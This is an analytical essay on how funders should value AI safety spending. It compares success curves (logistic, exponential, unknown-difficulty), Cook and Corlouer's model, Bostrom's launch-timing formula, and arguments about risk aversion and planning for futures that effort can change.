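Both q and the average leverage depend on how finely one describes the starting conditions. Copies of our civilization that look the same to us still differ in countless details. If the world is deterministic and the description includes every detail, all the futures that fit it end the same way, so q is always 0 or 1 and the average leverage is zero. A vaguer description combines easy and hard versions of the problem and gives an intermediate q, even though the world and what money can do in it are the same. Forethought uses copies that are indistinguishable to us, which has the odd consequence that we could make the future look harder to change just by learning more about the present.

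*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Bates entered in a 2022 prize contest, argues that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of AGI catastrophe is below 3%. A commenter on the essay found a way around the natural conclusion that there is little risk for safety work to reduce in most worlds, and perhaps little chance of reducing it in the few dangerous ones.

The commenter imagines drawing a ball from one of two urns, with a 10% overall chance that the ball is dangerous. Each urn could have an even chance of being used, with risks of 9.9% and 10.1%. Or there could be a 90% chance of drawing from an urn with a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of drawing from one with a 99.1% risk. By the leverage formula, the second arrangement looks about 50 times worse for anyone trying to help.

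But the formula assumes that people can affect only the draw from the urn. If they can affect which urn they get, they can reduce the risk far more in the second arrangement. Cutting the chance of the worse urn by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.99 points in that arrangement, but by only 0.002 points in the first. Similarly, in the city council example, if the mayor is still open to persuasion, one good meeting with her may achieve more than weeks of lobbying everyone else.

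The commenter therefore advises assigning probabilities only to things the effort can't change, working out what the effort would do in each case, and averaging the results. For AI, funders would need to ask why q might be extreme. Suppose a quarter of experts think safe AGI is hardly any harder to build than unsafe AGI, and the rest think it is much harder. If they disagree about a fact of computer science, funders can't change the answer. But they may instead disagree about who will build AGI, because well-resourced developers could easily afford a safety team and many small ones couldn't. Funders would be just as uncertain in that case, but they could do far more to change the outcome, by trying to keep AGI out of the hands of developers who can't make it safe.

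### Whether there is a true fraction

Bates uses the example of a house to defend thinking about a spread of risks. The owner has heard that the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then says that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance and all the others about 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because the two kinds of house call for different precautions. The example usefully qualifies one of Forethought's rules of thumb, which is to prefer problems whose difficulty you already know, because it is sometimes worth paying to find out how difficult a problem is.

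Another commenter doubted that a house, or AGI, has an objective chance of disaster. On this view, a biased coin has one because you can toss it repeatedly, but a house either burns down or doesn't, and the news about Smith is simply more evidence to put into a single probability. This objection is serious for Forethought's "true fraction", which depends on rerunning history, which no one can do. It is much less serious for the urn method. How hard it is to make AGI safe is a fact about the world, even if nobody knows it, and a funder can ask what a grant would achieve at each level of difficulty without believing in objective chances.

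A funder who has no idea what q is can represent that ignorance in several reasonable ways, which give different values for average leverage. A flat distribution over q gives 0.167, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.125. Forethought also considers a flat distribution over the logarithm of the odds, which gives 0.054 if the odds range from 1 in 10,000 to 10,000 to 1. The highest result is about three times the lowest, which is about the same gap as between the two funders who both said 50%.

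In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) shows that the probability of catastrophe also depends on how many ways to survive a model counts. He examines a model with four, such as a ban on very powerful AI or reliable oversight of it. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%. Adding a fifth 50% chance, to cover ways to survive that nobody has thought of, halves this to 3.125%. Counting those as four separate 50% chances instead lowers it to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give the chance of doom a number, or even a range, without assuming something about what we've overlooked.

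He also points out that attempts to help can interfere with each other. A failed attempt at a ban might stop the research needed to oversee the AI that eventually arrives. So campaigning for a ban could make one way of surviving more likely and another less likely. A funder can still estimate the net effect, but not from q alone.

### Nearly certain outcomes that effort can change

A low or high q also doesn't show that an outcome can't be changed. The leverage formula is for small efforts and can be far off for large ones. A grant that raises the odds of success by 1% does 25 times as much good when q is 50% as when it is 1%. But an effort large enough to multiply the odds by 100 raises a 50% chance to 99% and a 1% chance to about 50%, a gain of 49 percentage points in both cases.

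Even a small effort can change a near-certain outcome if it is the right one. A bath with the tap running will almost certainly overflow if nobody turns the tap off, but anyone in the house can do that. A fair coin toss has a q of exactly 0.5, yet the people watching cannot influence it. Forethought's model allows for both cases because it treats the amount by which effort shifts the odds as a separate quantity, which can be very large or close to zero. A funder using the model has to estimate that quantity too, and cannot infer it from q or the probability of catastrophe.

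## How the chance of success rises with effort

Forethought's leverage formula assumes that a given effort shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount from any starting point. That is one guess about the success curve, the graph of Q against effort. Other reasonable guesses lead to very different advice for funders.

In the ten futures described earlier, Q rises in a step whenever total spending passes the amount needed for success in one of them. With enough possible thresholds, the steps merge into a smooth curve. An extra dollar raises Q by the chance that it crosses the threshold, so the shape of the curve depends entirely on how likely the funder thinks each threshold is.

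### The logistic curve

A funder who has a rough idea of the required effort, and thinks that much smaller or larger amounts are unlikely, will believe in an S-shaped curve. The usual formula for one is the logistic:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(x − x₀)))

Here x is effort, x₀ is the effort at which Q reaches 50%, and l sets the steepness. Cook and Corlouer's model uses this shape, with preparedness in place of money. Rearranging the formula gives

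ln(Q/(1 − Q)) = l(x − x₀)

The left side is the log-odds of success, so each unit of effort adds l to the log-odds. To find the marginal effect, differentiate both sides with respect to x. The left side becomes (dQ/dx) / (Q(1 − Q)) and the right side becomes l, so

dQ/dx = l·Q(1 − Q)

This is Forethought's leverage multiplied by l, so the same extra effort raises Q about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%. If l were 0.5 per billion dollars, an extra $10 million would raise Q by 12.5 basis points if Q starts at 50%, but by only about half a basis point if it starts at 1%.

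Below 50%, each dollar raises the chance of success more than the one before it. In this example, going from 1% to 50% costs $9.2 billion, an average of $1.9 million per basis point, but the first basis point costs about $20 million. A donor who stopped after the first few grants would wrongly conclude that AI safety was very poor value at any scale.

The factor of 25 assumes that each extra billion dollars multiplies the odds of success by a fixed number. Perhaps each doubling of spending does so instead. If a doubling of spending doubles the odds, then getting from 1% to 50% takes 99 times as much money, and an extra dollar at 50% raises the chance of success only a quarter as much as it did at 1%. If a doubling quadruples the odds, getting to 50% takes about ten times as much money, and an extra dollar there raises the chance two and a half times as much as at 1%. So a funder who believes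 that Q is now 50% can't assume that an extra dollar achieves more than it used to.

### The exponential curve

Now imagine a search in which every dollar has the same chance of finding the answer, as long as nobody has found it yet. This gives

Q = 1 − e^(−αx)

where α measures how productive the search is. Jones uses this shape for the part of existential risk that spending can remove. The marginal effect is αe^(−αx), which equals α(1 − Q). It is highest when x is zero, so the first dollar is worth the most.

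If α is 0.1 per billion dollars, the first billion raises Q, the chance of success, by 9.5 percentage points. After $10 billion Q is 63%, and the next billion adds 3.5 points. After $30 billion Q is 95%, and the next billion adds less than half a point. Every $6.9 billion halves the remaining chance of failure.

The exponential curve is almost the same as the logistic curve when Q is close to 1, because Q(1 − Q) is then close to 1 − Q. The curves differ most at the start. A dollar spent at Q = 50% raises Q about half as much as a dollar spent at Q = 1% on the exponential curve, but 25 times as much on the logistic curve.

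The exponential curve suits a field that already has trained people and sensible projects ready to fund. It fits poorly when a field must spend years building tools and training researchers before anyone can attempt the main problem.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Both of these curves require some idea of scale, such as a value for x₀ or α. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers what to do without one. He covers problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't estimate even to the nearest power of ten, such as economical fusion power or a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but someone could estimate the resources needed. Roughly, he counts a problem as this uncertain if no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of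 containing the amount of resources it would take.

Someone this ignorant should spread belief over many powers of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating the spread as flat on a logarithmic scale, between the lowest plausible cost a and the highest plausible cost b. The chance of success after spending z is then

Q = ln(z/a) / ln(b/a)

and the marginal effect is 1/(z·ln(b/a)). He admits that the flat shape is crude, but in his example it is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

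Suppose the required cost of AI safety could be anything from $100 million ($10^8) to $100 trillion ($10^14). That is six powers of ten, so each tenfold increase in spending adds one sixth, or 16.7 percentage points, and each doubling adds 5.0 points. The price of progress rises in proportion to what people have already spent:

| Total spent | Q | Cost of the next basis point |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 16.7% | $1.4 million |
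| $10 billion | 33.3% | $14 million |
| $100 billion | 50.0% | $140 million |
| $1 trillion | 66.7% | $1.4 billion |

If the world would spend $10 billion anyway and an actor could raise that to $100 billion, a third of the same range is World A, a sixth is World B, and half is World C.

Failure so far is also evidence about the cost of a solution. If people have spent z and would have noticed success, the cost must be higher than z, so Cotton-Barratt removes the part of the range below it. After $10 billion without success, only four powers of ten remain in the example, and the next doubling has a 7.5% chance of working instead of 5.0%. Failure raises the chance because the upper limit stays fixed at $100 trillion. He also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under that distribution, the chance per doubling stays the same however long the failure lasts. Neither distribution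 allows for the possibility that the problem has no solution.

The update may not apply to AI safety. Nobody can be sure a safety method is good enough for AGI before AGI exists, so the lack of a recognized solution doesn't show that past spending was too little.

### How far to trust logarithmic returns

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* applies this reasoning to comparisons between causes. It assumes that a typical problem has a 10% chance of being solved when resources double. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. A problem ten times easier would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling. Most problems worth considering should lie between these two extremes, which differ in tractability by a factor of 100. The AI safety example above, at 5.0 points per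 doubling, is well within this range.

A commenter on the post called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting belief to drop once you know something about the problem. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't have produced one and distributed it to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Cotton-Barratt makes the same exception for any problem where a large part of the cost is predictable, because no smaller sum can be enough. If making AGI safe will require expensive testing at every major AI company, for instance, the total cost can't fall in the lower part of the range from $100 million upward, and early money achieves less than the formula suggests unless it attracts more.

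The post includes other exceptions. Clearing a pile of trash from a backyard takes roughly the same effort per load until the pile is gone, so returns are linear. Nobody works on teleportation, because physics may forbid it and nobody would know where to begin.

Cotton-Barratt separately argues that returns across a whole field of research are logarithmic. Suppose the field contains many problems, whose difficulties are spread evenly over several powers of ten and are unrelated to the value of solving them. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each power of ten contains about as many problems as the last, with about the same total benefit, but takes ten times the resources to solve. So each doubling of resources brings roughly the same benefit.

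He used a simple model of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, to test how much this depends on the order of work. If researchers work on all of them in parallel, the return to an extra unit of effort after 1,000 units is about a quarter of what it was after 200, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return falls by a factor of 1.4, rather than the logarithmic prediction of 2, because the field is running out of problems. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

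There is some evidence that real fields behave like this. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research. The tractability post adds the example of mathematics, where people prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially.

These fields produce benefits gradually, though. A new drug helps patients even if the next ten drugs fail. AI safety research may also produce useful results steadily, but success here means avoiding an existential catastrophe, and solving nine tenths of the necessary problems may not be enough. The evidence for logarithmic returns is therefore much stronger for research output than for Q.

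### Where AI safety stands

For someone who believes in the logistic curve, the value of a grant depends heavily on whether Q is now closer to 1% or to 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks we are at the bottom of the curve. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, summarizes his view that making advanced AI do what people want is extremely hard, that nobody has a plausible strategy, and that humanity is very likely doomed. He thinks people should still do whatever most improves the log-odds of survival, in a spirit he calls "dying with dignity". The reply accepts his forecast and his goal for the sake of argument, but objects to the spirit as too depressing to be useful.

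Yudkowsky still seems just as pessimistic. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a 2025 book in which they call for a global ban on advanced AI and regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom.

Pessimists can use log-odds to measure progress. Going from a 0.1% to a 0.2% chance of survival barely changes the probability, but it doubles the odds, just as going from 50% to 67% does. Log-odds also let people who disagree about the initial risk agree about how much a piece of research helped. Suppose a breakthrough lowers an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. The optimist's odds of survival rise from 4:1 to 9:1, and the pessimist's from 1:99 to 1:49. In both cases, the odds slightly more than double.

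There is a reasonable argument for this model. Suppose safety research has to reach some level of quality to succeed, and our uncertainty about the level it will reach follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution. If each good project raises the expected quality by the same amount, it also adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, wherever the threshold lies. But funders comparing AI safety with malaria need the change in probability, which is ten percentage points for the optimist and one for the pessimist.

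Log-odds are also a risky goal. Suppose one plan is sure to give a 2% chance of survival, while another is equally likely to leave the chance at 0.5% or raise it to 5%. The second plan has the better overall chance, 2.75%, but the lower average log-odds. A funder who wants humanity to survive should still choose the second plan.

The case against putting Q near the bottom is that too much is unsettled for failure to be nearly certain. AI of roughly human ability may or may not be fairly easy to control. Companies have commercial reasons to train their systems accurately, and moderately capable AI could do a great deal of safety research before more dangerous systems arrive. None of this has to go well, but if it might, better research, security or regulation could change the outcome at many points. On this view, a funder should support a wide range of decent projects. A funder who thinks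 only something extremely unlikely can help would spend more on gaining time and finding exceptional researchers.

The disagreement is partly about the shape of the curve. If the required cost could be anything from $100 million to $100 trillion, and people have spent $3 billion, Q is about 25%. A pessimist who puts Q at 1% needs specific knowledge about the problem. According to a comment on the tractability post, MIRI claimed such knowledge because it saw no promising approach to the core problem, which would make AI safety more like teleportation than an ordinary research question.

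Others in that discussion argued about a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a hard math problem without solving it. One thought that a chance below 1% of solving it in the next 100 hours could be reasonable, because the student has probably tried everything they know. Another was less sure, because an academic field can learn new methods in a way that one stuck student can't. The second view seems stronger for AI safety. Years without a convincing plan are a good reason to lower Q, but they are weak evidence that it is as low as 1%, and arguments that success is possible are equally weak evidence that it is 50%.

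### How long it is worth waiting

Delaying AGI also increases safety effort, because researchers have longer to work. Bostrom asks how long a delay would be best for people alive today. In his model, they face a constant risk of death until someone launches AGI. A successful launch cuts that risk so far that remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 1,400, while a failed one kills everyone. Safety work steadily reduces the chance of failure during the delay, but a longer delay also means that more people die before the launch.

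If the risk of failure falls at a constant proportional rate r, the best time to launch is when it reaches

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual death rate before AGI (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). This formula follows from the assumptions just described. Take a starting risk of 50%. If safety work reduces it by 1% of its value each year, waiting isn't worthwhile and people should launch at once. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait about nine years, until the risk is 19%. If it falls by 90% a year, less than two years is enough to bring it to 1%.

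In Bostrom's model, long delays are worthwhile only when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. What counts as slow depends on the starting risk. If that risk is 99%, even progress of 1% a year would justify waiting about 35 years. If the risk is extremely high and doesn't fall at all, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

Bostrom also expects safety progress to be uneven. In his view, it will be very rapid in the first weeks or months after AGI-ready systems exist, because researchers can finally study the systems themselves. It will stay fast for perhaps another year and then slow down. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once such systems exist. For a funder, the same research budget might buy far more progress in the year after they appear than in the ten years before.

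Bostrom's advice to launch early when progress is slow does not apply to every funder. In that analysis, he counts ordinary deaths as the harm of waiting and gives no weight to future generations. For a funder who cares only about avoiding existential catastrophe, slow safety work is no reason to hurry, unless other existential risks build up in the meantime. Bostrom cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be best if future people count too.

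### Small donors and large donors

The table below gives the average cost of raising Q by one basis point for a donor with $10 million and a donor with $10 billion. It uses the made-up parameters from the examples above.

| Curve and starting point | $10 million donor | $10 billion donor |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Q at 1% | $20 million | $1.7 million |
| Logistic, Q at 50% | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |
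| Exponential, nothing spent yet | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Unknown difficulty, $1 billion spent | $1.4 million | $5.8 million |

Comparisons along a row are more informative than comparisons down a column, which mean little because the steepness of each curve is an assumption. At the bottom of the logistic curve, the large donor gets about twelve times as much per dollar as the small one. In every other row, the small donor gets more per dollar.

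A large donor at the bottom of the logistic curve should therefore avoid spending too little to reach its steep part. Spending $2 billion would raise Q only from 1% to 2.7%, at about $12 million per basis point, while spending $10 billion would raise it to 60%. If $10 billion isn't available, the $2 billion may do more good in another cause. On the exponential curve, a large donor can keep giving until the next basis point costs more than it is worth. If the problem's difficulty is unknown, the donor should expect the cost per basis point to climb quickly, since the $90 billion needed to go from $10 billion to $100 billion adds only 16.7 percentage points.

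The value of a small gift depends mainly on how much everyone else will spend before AGI arrives. At the bottom of the logistic curve, a small gift is worth little alone, but it becomes 25 times more valuable if other donors later bring Q to 50%. On the other two curves, later spending makes the gift less valuable. If total spending rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, a dollar spent on a problem of unknown difficulty buys a tenth as much.

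The large sums expected from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff could therefore make today's small gifts look much better or much worse. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, all else being equal, the prospect of more people working on a risk later favors working on it early. But he assumes diminishing returns, whereas returns increase on the lower half of the logistic curve.

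Donors who can't decide between curves should average the gains in Q, not the costs per basis point. Suppose a donor thinks the first and last rows of the table are equally likely. The $10 million gift would raise Q by 0.5 basis points in one case and 7.2 in the other, for an average of 3.85, or $2.6 million per basis point. For the $10 billion donor, the average gain is 38 percentage points, also at $2.6 million per basis point. With these numbers, neither the small donor nor the large one has an advantage when the curve is uncertain.

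## The argument for planning as if the outcome can be changed

A success curve describes only World B. Cook and Corlouer tell funders to plan with that curve alone, even if they think World A or World C is far more likely. Doctors do something similar, so this need not be wishful thinking. An infection may clear up by itself, be untreatable, or respond to an antibiotic. A doctor choosing between two antibiotics compares how well they work in the third case, because the choice makes no difference in the other two.

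The argument for funders has three premises:

1. In Worlds A and C, effort doesn't change the outcome.
2. The funder's only aim is to make success as probable as possible.
3. The probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C are the same whichever plan the funder chooses.

It follows that the plan with the highest Q also has the highest overall probability of success. For any two plans x and y,

[p_A + p_B·Q(x)] − [p_A + p_B·Q(y)] = p_B·[Q(x) − Q(y)]

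If p_B is above zero, the right side is positive exactly when Q(x) is higher than Q(y), so both measures rank the plans in the same order.

The proof doesn't require an estimate of p_B. Two funders who put p_B at 50% and 1% should back the same AI safety projects if they agree about what would help in World B. A funder who can't settle on a value should back them too.

However, the proof preserves only the order of the plans. Cook and Corlouer report that their best spending schedule is generally 5 to 15% better than spending only the interest. Suppose it raises Q from 0.20 to 0.23, a 15% improvement. If p_A is 0.2 and p_B is 0.5, the overall probability of success rises by only 5%, from 0.30 to 0.315, because World A adds the same 0.2 to the probability under both plans.

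### Entering the wrong probability

The commonest way to misuse the argument is the slip described earlier, in which the funder with shares of 20%, 50% and 30% enters the overall 28% instead of the World B figure of 16%. On the logistic curve, with steepness l, the correct marginal effect of effort on the overall probability is

p_B·l·Q(1 − Q) = 0.5 × l × 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.0672·l

If the funder enters 28% and forgets about p_B, the result is

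l × 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.2016·l

This estimate is three times too high. Leaving out p_B doubles it, and starting from the wrong point on the curve multiplies it by another 1.5. A program that really costs $10 million per basis point would seem to cost $3.3 million.

This mistake always exaggerates what effort can do if Worlds A and C have any probability. Average leverage is m(1 − m) minus the variance in the chance of success, and the mistaken calculation leaves out the variance, which is never negative. The chance of success is 1 in World A, 0.16 in World B and 0 in World C, so the variance is 0.1344 and average leverage is 0.2016 − 0.1344 = 0.0672.

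Using the wrong probability can also change the spending plan. In Cook and Corlouer's "medium" difficulty case, the probability of success if AGI arrived this year is 10%, and in their "easy" case it is 25%. A funder with the same three shares who believes in the medium case has an overall probability of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%, and could easily pick the easy case by mistake because the figures match. If the median date for AGI is 2040, this mistake would raise the model's recommended spending for this decade from roughly 12% of capital a year to roughly 18%. Part of that increase comes from the steeper success curve in the easy case, so the wrong probability alone might not produce all of it.

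### Money that has other uses

The second premise is false for anyone who cares about something besides AI. Cook and Corlouer accept this and say their model best suits a funder who first divides money between views of how to do good, as Open Philanthropy did. Such a funder needs p_B when deciding how much to set aside for AI, but can ignore it when choosing AI grants.

If V is the value of success compared with failure, another dollar of AI safety spending is worth p_B·Q′·V, where Q′ is how much that dollar raises Q. When returns diminish from the start, the funder should keep spending until this value equals that of a dollar spent elsewhere.

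To see how much p_B can matter, take the exponential curve, with the first billion dollars raising Q by about ten percentage points. Assume that certain success, compared with certain failure, is worth as much to the funder as $200 billion spent on other causes, or $20 million per basis point. The best total budget for AI safety is then:

| p_B | Best budget |
|---|---|
| 50% | $23 billion |
| 25% | $16 billion |
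| 10% | $7 billion |
| 5% or less | nothing |

Each halving of p_B cuts the budget by $6.9 billion, until it reaches zero. A funder whose p_B is 5% and one whose p_B is 50% would still agree about which AI projects are best, but only the funder at 50% should pay for any of them.

Cook and Corlouer's own results need the same correction. They calculate how the model's score changes with the money available at the start, and offer the figures to donors who are comparing causes. The score is the probability of success, discounted for other catastrophes. With 10% more than their assumed $4 billion, the score rises from 0.317 to 0.332, which works out to $2.7 million per basis point. But a donor who has followed their advice has entered only World B beliefs, and must still multiply the gain by p_B, a step Cook and Corlouer don't mention. The cost is then $5.3 million per basis point if p_B is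 50% and $53 million if it is 5%.

People make the same mistake in conversation. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who is fairly sure that developers will solve alignment, the problem of making AI act as intended, by default. People keep asking him whether he is really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. According to the post, 1% of something huge is still huge, but you should notice if your top priority has arguably become 100 times less important.

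The post is right about this, because the researcher's friends have a good argument about which safety project he should choose but are using it to decide whether he should work on safety at all. How much less important the work has become depends on his starting p_B. A fall from 100% to 1% reduces its importance by a factor of 100, while a fall from 10% to 1% reduces it by a factor of ten.

A commenter objected that alignment by default is a minority opinion. The post's author agreed that nobody should be 99% sure of it after taking other people's views into account. If the researcher gives his own view a 50% chance of being right, and thinks p_B is 1% if he is right and 30% if he is wrong, his overall p_B is 15.5%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that he is wrong. This is a different reason to stay in the field from the one his friends gave him, but it may be a fairly strong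 one for a confident optimist who takes disagreement seriously.

### What a good outcome leaves to be done

Cook and Corlouer also note that a funder may value money left over after AGI arrives. This makes World A matter, because unspent money is useful there and useless to people who are dead. Suppose a funder has a budget M, spends s of it on AI safety before AGI, and thinks that each leftover billion would increase the value of a successful future by a fraction v. The funder should then maximize

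(p_A + p_B·Q(s)) × (1 + v(M − s))

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero and dividing by p_B gives

Q′(s)·(1 + v(M − s)) = v·(p_A/p_B + Q(s))

World C doesn't affect how much to spend, since neither spending nor saving achieves anything there. Of the three probabilities, only the ratio of p_A to p_B matters. With $10 billion, the same exponential curve and a v of 1%, a funder who assigns a 20% probability to World A and 50% to World B should spend everything. If those probabilities are 40% and 10%, the funder should spend about $8 billion. At 50% and 5%, the best amount is under $1 billion.

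The value of v is very uncertain. A successful AGI might make everyone so rich that old donations hardly matter, or it might give donors projects far better than any available now.

Some good outcomes are also better than others, but in Cook and Corlouer's model every outcome is either a success or a failure. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* lists problems that would remain after developers solved alignment, such as how society can use such powerful systems responsibly, and how to avoid torturing AI systems if they can feel. Work on these problems could greatly improve a World A future without affecting whether it counts as a success. A funder who cares about these improvements can define success more strictly, which moves some futures from World A to World B, or can count the improvements separately. In either case, the funder can no longer identify the best plan by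 finding the highest Q under the original definition.

### Plans that change the odds of each world

The first premise is true by definition, since Worlds A and C are the futures in which effort changes nothing. But the proof also assumes that every future belongs to World A, B or C, which leaves out World D, the futures that effort turns from good to bad. With a p_B of 50%, a plan that raises Q by four percentage points but ruins 3% of all futures would lower the overall probability of success by one point. A harmless plan that raises Q by two points would increase it by one. Someone who looks only at World B would choose the first plan because it raises Q more.

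The third premise fails when a plan changes the shares themselves. For small changes,

change in P(success) = change in p_A + Q × change in p_B + p_B × change in Q

In the running example, raising Q from 16% to 20% adds two percentage points to the overall probability. Compare plans that each move 3% of all futures from one world to another:

| Move | Gain in P(success) |
|---|---|
| From World C to World A | 3.0 percentage points |
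| From World B to World A | 2.5 percentage points |
| From World C to World B | 0.5 percentage points |

All three plans leave Q at 16%, so a funder who ranks plans by how much they change Q would score all three at zero and overlook two that do better than the research.

Cook and Corlouer touch on this when they discuss research by people outside the funder's control. They write that if there is a lot of it, the funder's own schedule hardly matters, and that perhaps the real challenge is to make that happen. Their model can't directly represent a plan to do so, and it can't represent shares that vary with the date AGI arrives.

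Defining the worlds more carefully repairs the premise. If World B contains every future that anything within the funder's power could save, then it already includes a future that a treaty would save. The shares are then fixed, and Q has to cover every way of helping. Problems arise when a funder defines the worlds by, for example, what research can do and then uses them to judge a campaign for regulation.

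An argument about delaying AI shows why it matters how funders classify possible futures. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, discussed delay with Nate Soares of MIRI in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, soon after Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Habryka thought governments might slow AI down with ordinary paperwork, as they have slowed many other industries, and that an extra ten years would let new people try to solve the problem. He also hoped for very different approaches, such as using biotechnology to make people more intelligent.

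Soares agreed that ten years was well worth having, but he had already watched people try for ten years and wasn't impressed. The approaches he thought had a chance needed more like 30 to 50 years. He guessed that the new attention from governments had doubled humanity's odds, "from ~0% to ~0%".

Habryka and Soares didn't use the language of worlds, but in those terms a delay mostly moves futures from World C to World B, where someone still has to find a solution. The value of a delay therefore depends on Q in the futures it moves, and a funder can't score it by its length alone. Habryka had more hope than Soares that newcomers would find a solution, though he allowed that this might be wishful thinking.

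### Donors who want to be sure of making a difference

Some donors would rather do a modest amount of good for certain than take a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount. The philosopher Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that people who feel this way about their own impact shouldn't work on extinction risk. The chance that one person's contribution determines whether humanity goes extinct early is minuscule.

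The chance that a grant changes the outcome can't be higher than p_B. In the earlier example, $100 million raises Q from 0.160 to 0.162, so the grant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome if p_B is 50%, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance if p_B is 5%. Malaria nets look much better to a funder who minds that the grant will almost certainly not change the outcome.

Greaves distinguishes wanting to be sure of making a difference from ordinary risk aversion, which concerns how well the world goes rather than how much the donor contributes. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't change the ranking of AI plans if the only possible outcomes are success and failure, because a higher chance of success is better however cautious the donor is. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference should also rank AI plans by Q, as long as none of them can do harm.

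The ranking can change if plans can backfire. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk and, if it does, a 55% chance of lowering it and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, the project would lower the risk. But a funder who counts harm 25% more heavily than benefit would turn it down, because 45 × 1.25 is 56.25, which is more than 55.

Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that preferences of this kind conflict with benevolence, understood as wanting the world to be better. One of their objections is that such preferences violate stochastic dominance, the principle that you should prefer an option if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. A policy that would save 30% of all futures and ruin a different 29% would raise the chance of success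 by one percentage point, so anyone who simply wants success should adopt it. A donor who hates doing harm would refuse, because the policy is almost as likely to ruin the future as to save it.

Their other objection is that such preferences can be collectively self-defeating. Imagine 100 donors who could each add 0.1 percentage points to the probability of success. Each buys malaria nets instead, because a single gift to AI safety would almost certainly change nothing. Together they could have raised the probability of success by about ten percentage points, if later gifts helped as much as earlier ones, and every donor might have preferred that to the nets.

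I find these objections persuasive against a strong wish to make the difference oneself, but they are weaker against caution about doing harm.

A one-point gain is a small difference between two large and very uncertain numbers. The policy might cause a loss instead, so a funder could reasonably refuse it.

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, is part of a series on whether maximizing expected value favors work on existential risk over all other causes, and on alternatives to maximizing it. The group found no decisive argument for any single theory of choice under risk. It therefore plans to keep calculating expected values, but also to apply risk-averse theories and look for options that do well under all of them, such as corporate campaigns for chickens.

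*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* reaches a related conclusion about individual donors. Aversion to risk or to unknown probabilities can be a good reason to divide money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. The value of p_B is especially uncertain. A donor who thinks it could be anywhere from 5% to 50% can still rank AI projects with confidence, but may have good reason to split the money between AI and malaria.

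### Betting on hope

Yudkowsky accepts that survival is worth fighting for even when it is very unlikely, but he objects to planning as if some hopeful assumption were true. People tell him they may as well act as if their clever scheme will work, since everyone dies if it doesn't. He thinks they are then planning for a world that is easier to save than the real one.

His main practical worry is that nobody makes only one such assumption. Whenever people meet another unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Each assumption makes the world they are planning for less likely, and they don't keep track of how unlikely it has become. He says that if this kind of bet were ever justified, a person could make only one. He also thinks desperate schemes tend to do harm and use up resources that more realistic work needs.

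The proof allows a funder to assume that effort matters, which is all World B means. It doesn't allow a funder to assume that effort matters in some particular convenient way, which is what he warns against. Suppose a scheme needs five things to be true, each with an independent 30% chance within World B. All five hold in only 0.24% of World B, so even if the scheme is then certain to work, it raises Q by at most 0.24 percentage points. A dull project that raises Q by one point across the whole of World B is about four times as good.

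The joint chance is this low only if the assumptions are independent. If all five are true or false together, it is 30%. Soares told Habryka that most of his hope rested on a possibility like this, that the world might differ from his picture of it in some deep way that makes all his errors correlated.

Assumptions may also be plausible separately but less likely to hold together. Soares objects to plans that rely on "decently strong AI" because they tend to assume at one point that the AI is weak enough not to kill anyone, and at another that it is strong enough to save everyone. Such a plan needs a single system that meets both conditions.

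Jeffrey Ladish offers a more encouraging version of the advice in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. A good player identifies them and plays to win if one turns up, without pretending that this is likely. Ladish says that people who can't see any outs in AI safety should look for some, rather than take the nearest option and try to make it work.

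He distinguishes improbable things that are comfortable to assume from things that have to work for humanity to avoid extinction. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others probably won't happen in time.

To decide whether to mark down a project that assumes governments will enforce some safety standard, funders can ask whether every future that ends well requires that enforcement. If so, the project is at no disadvantage to its rivals, because they all need enforcement too. If some futures end well without it, the project should score lower, because it would be useless in them.

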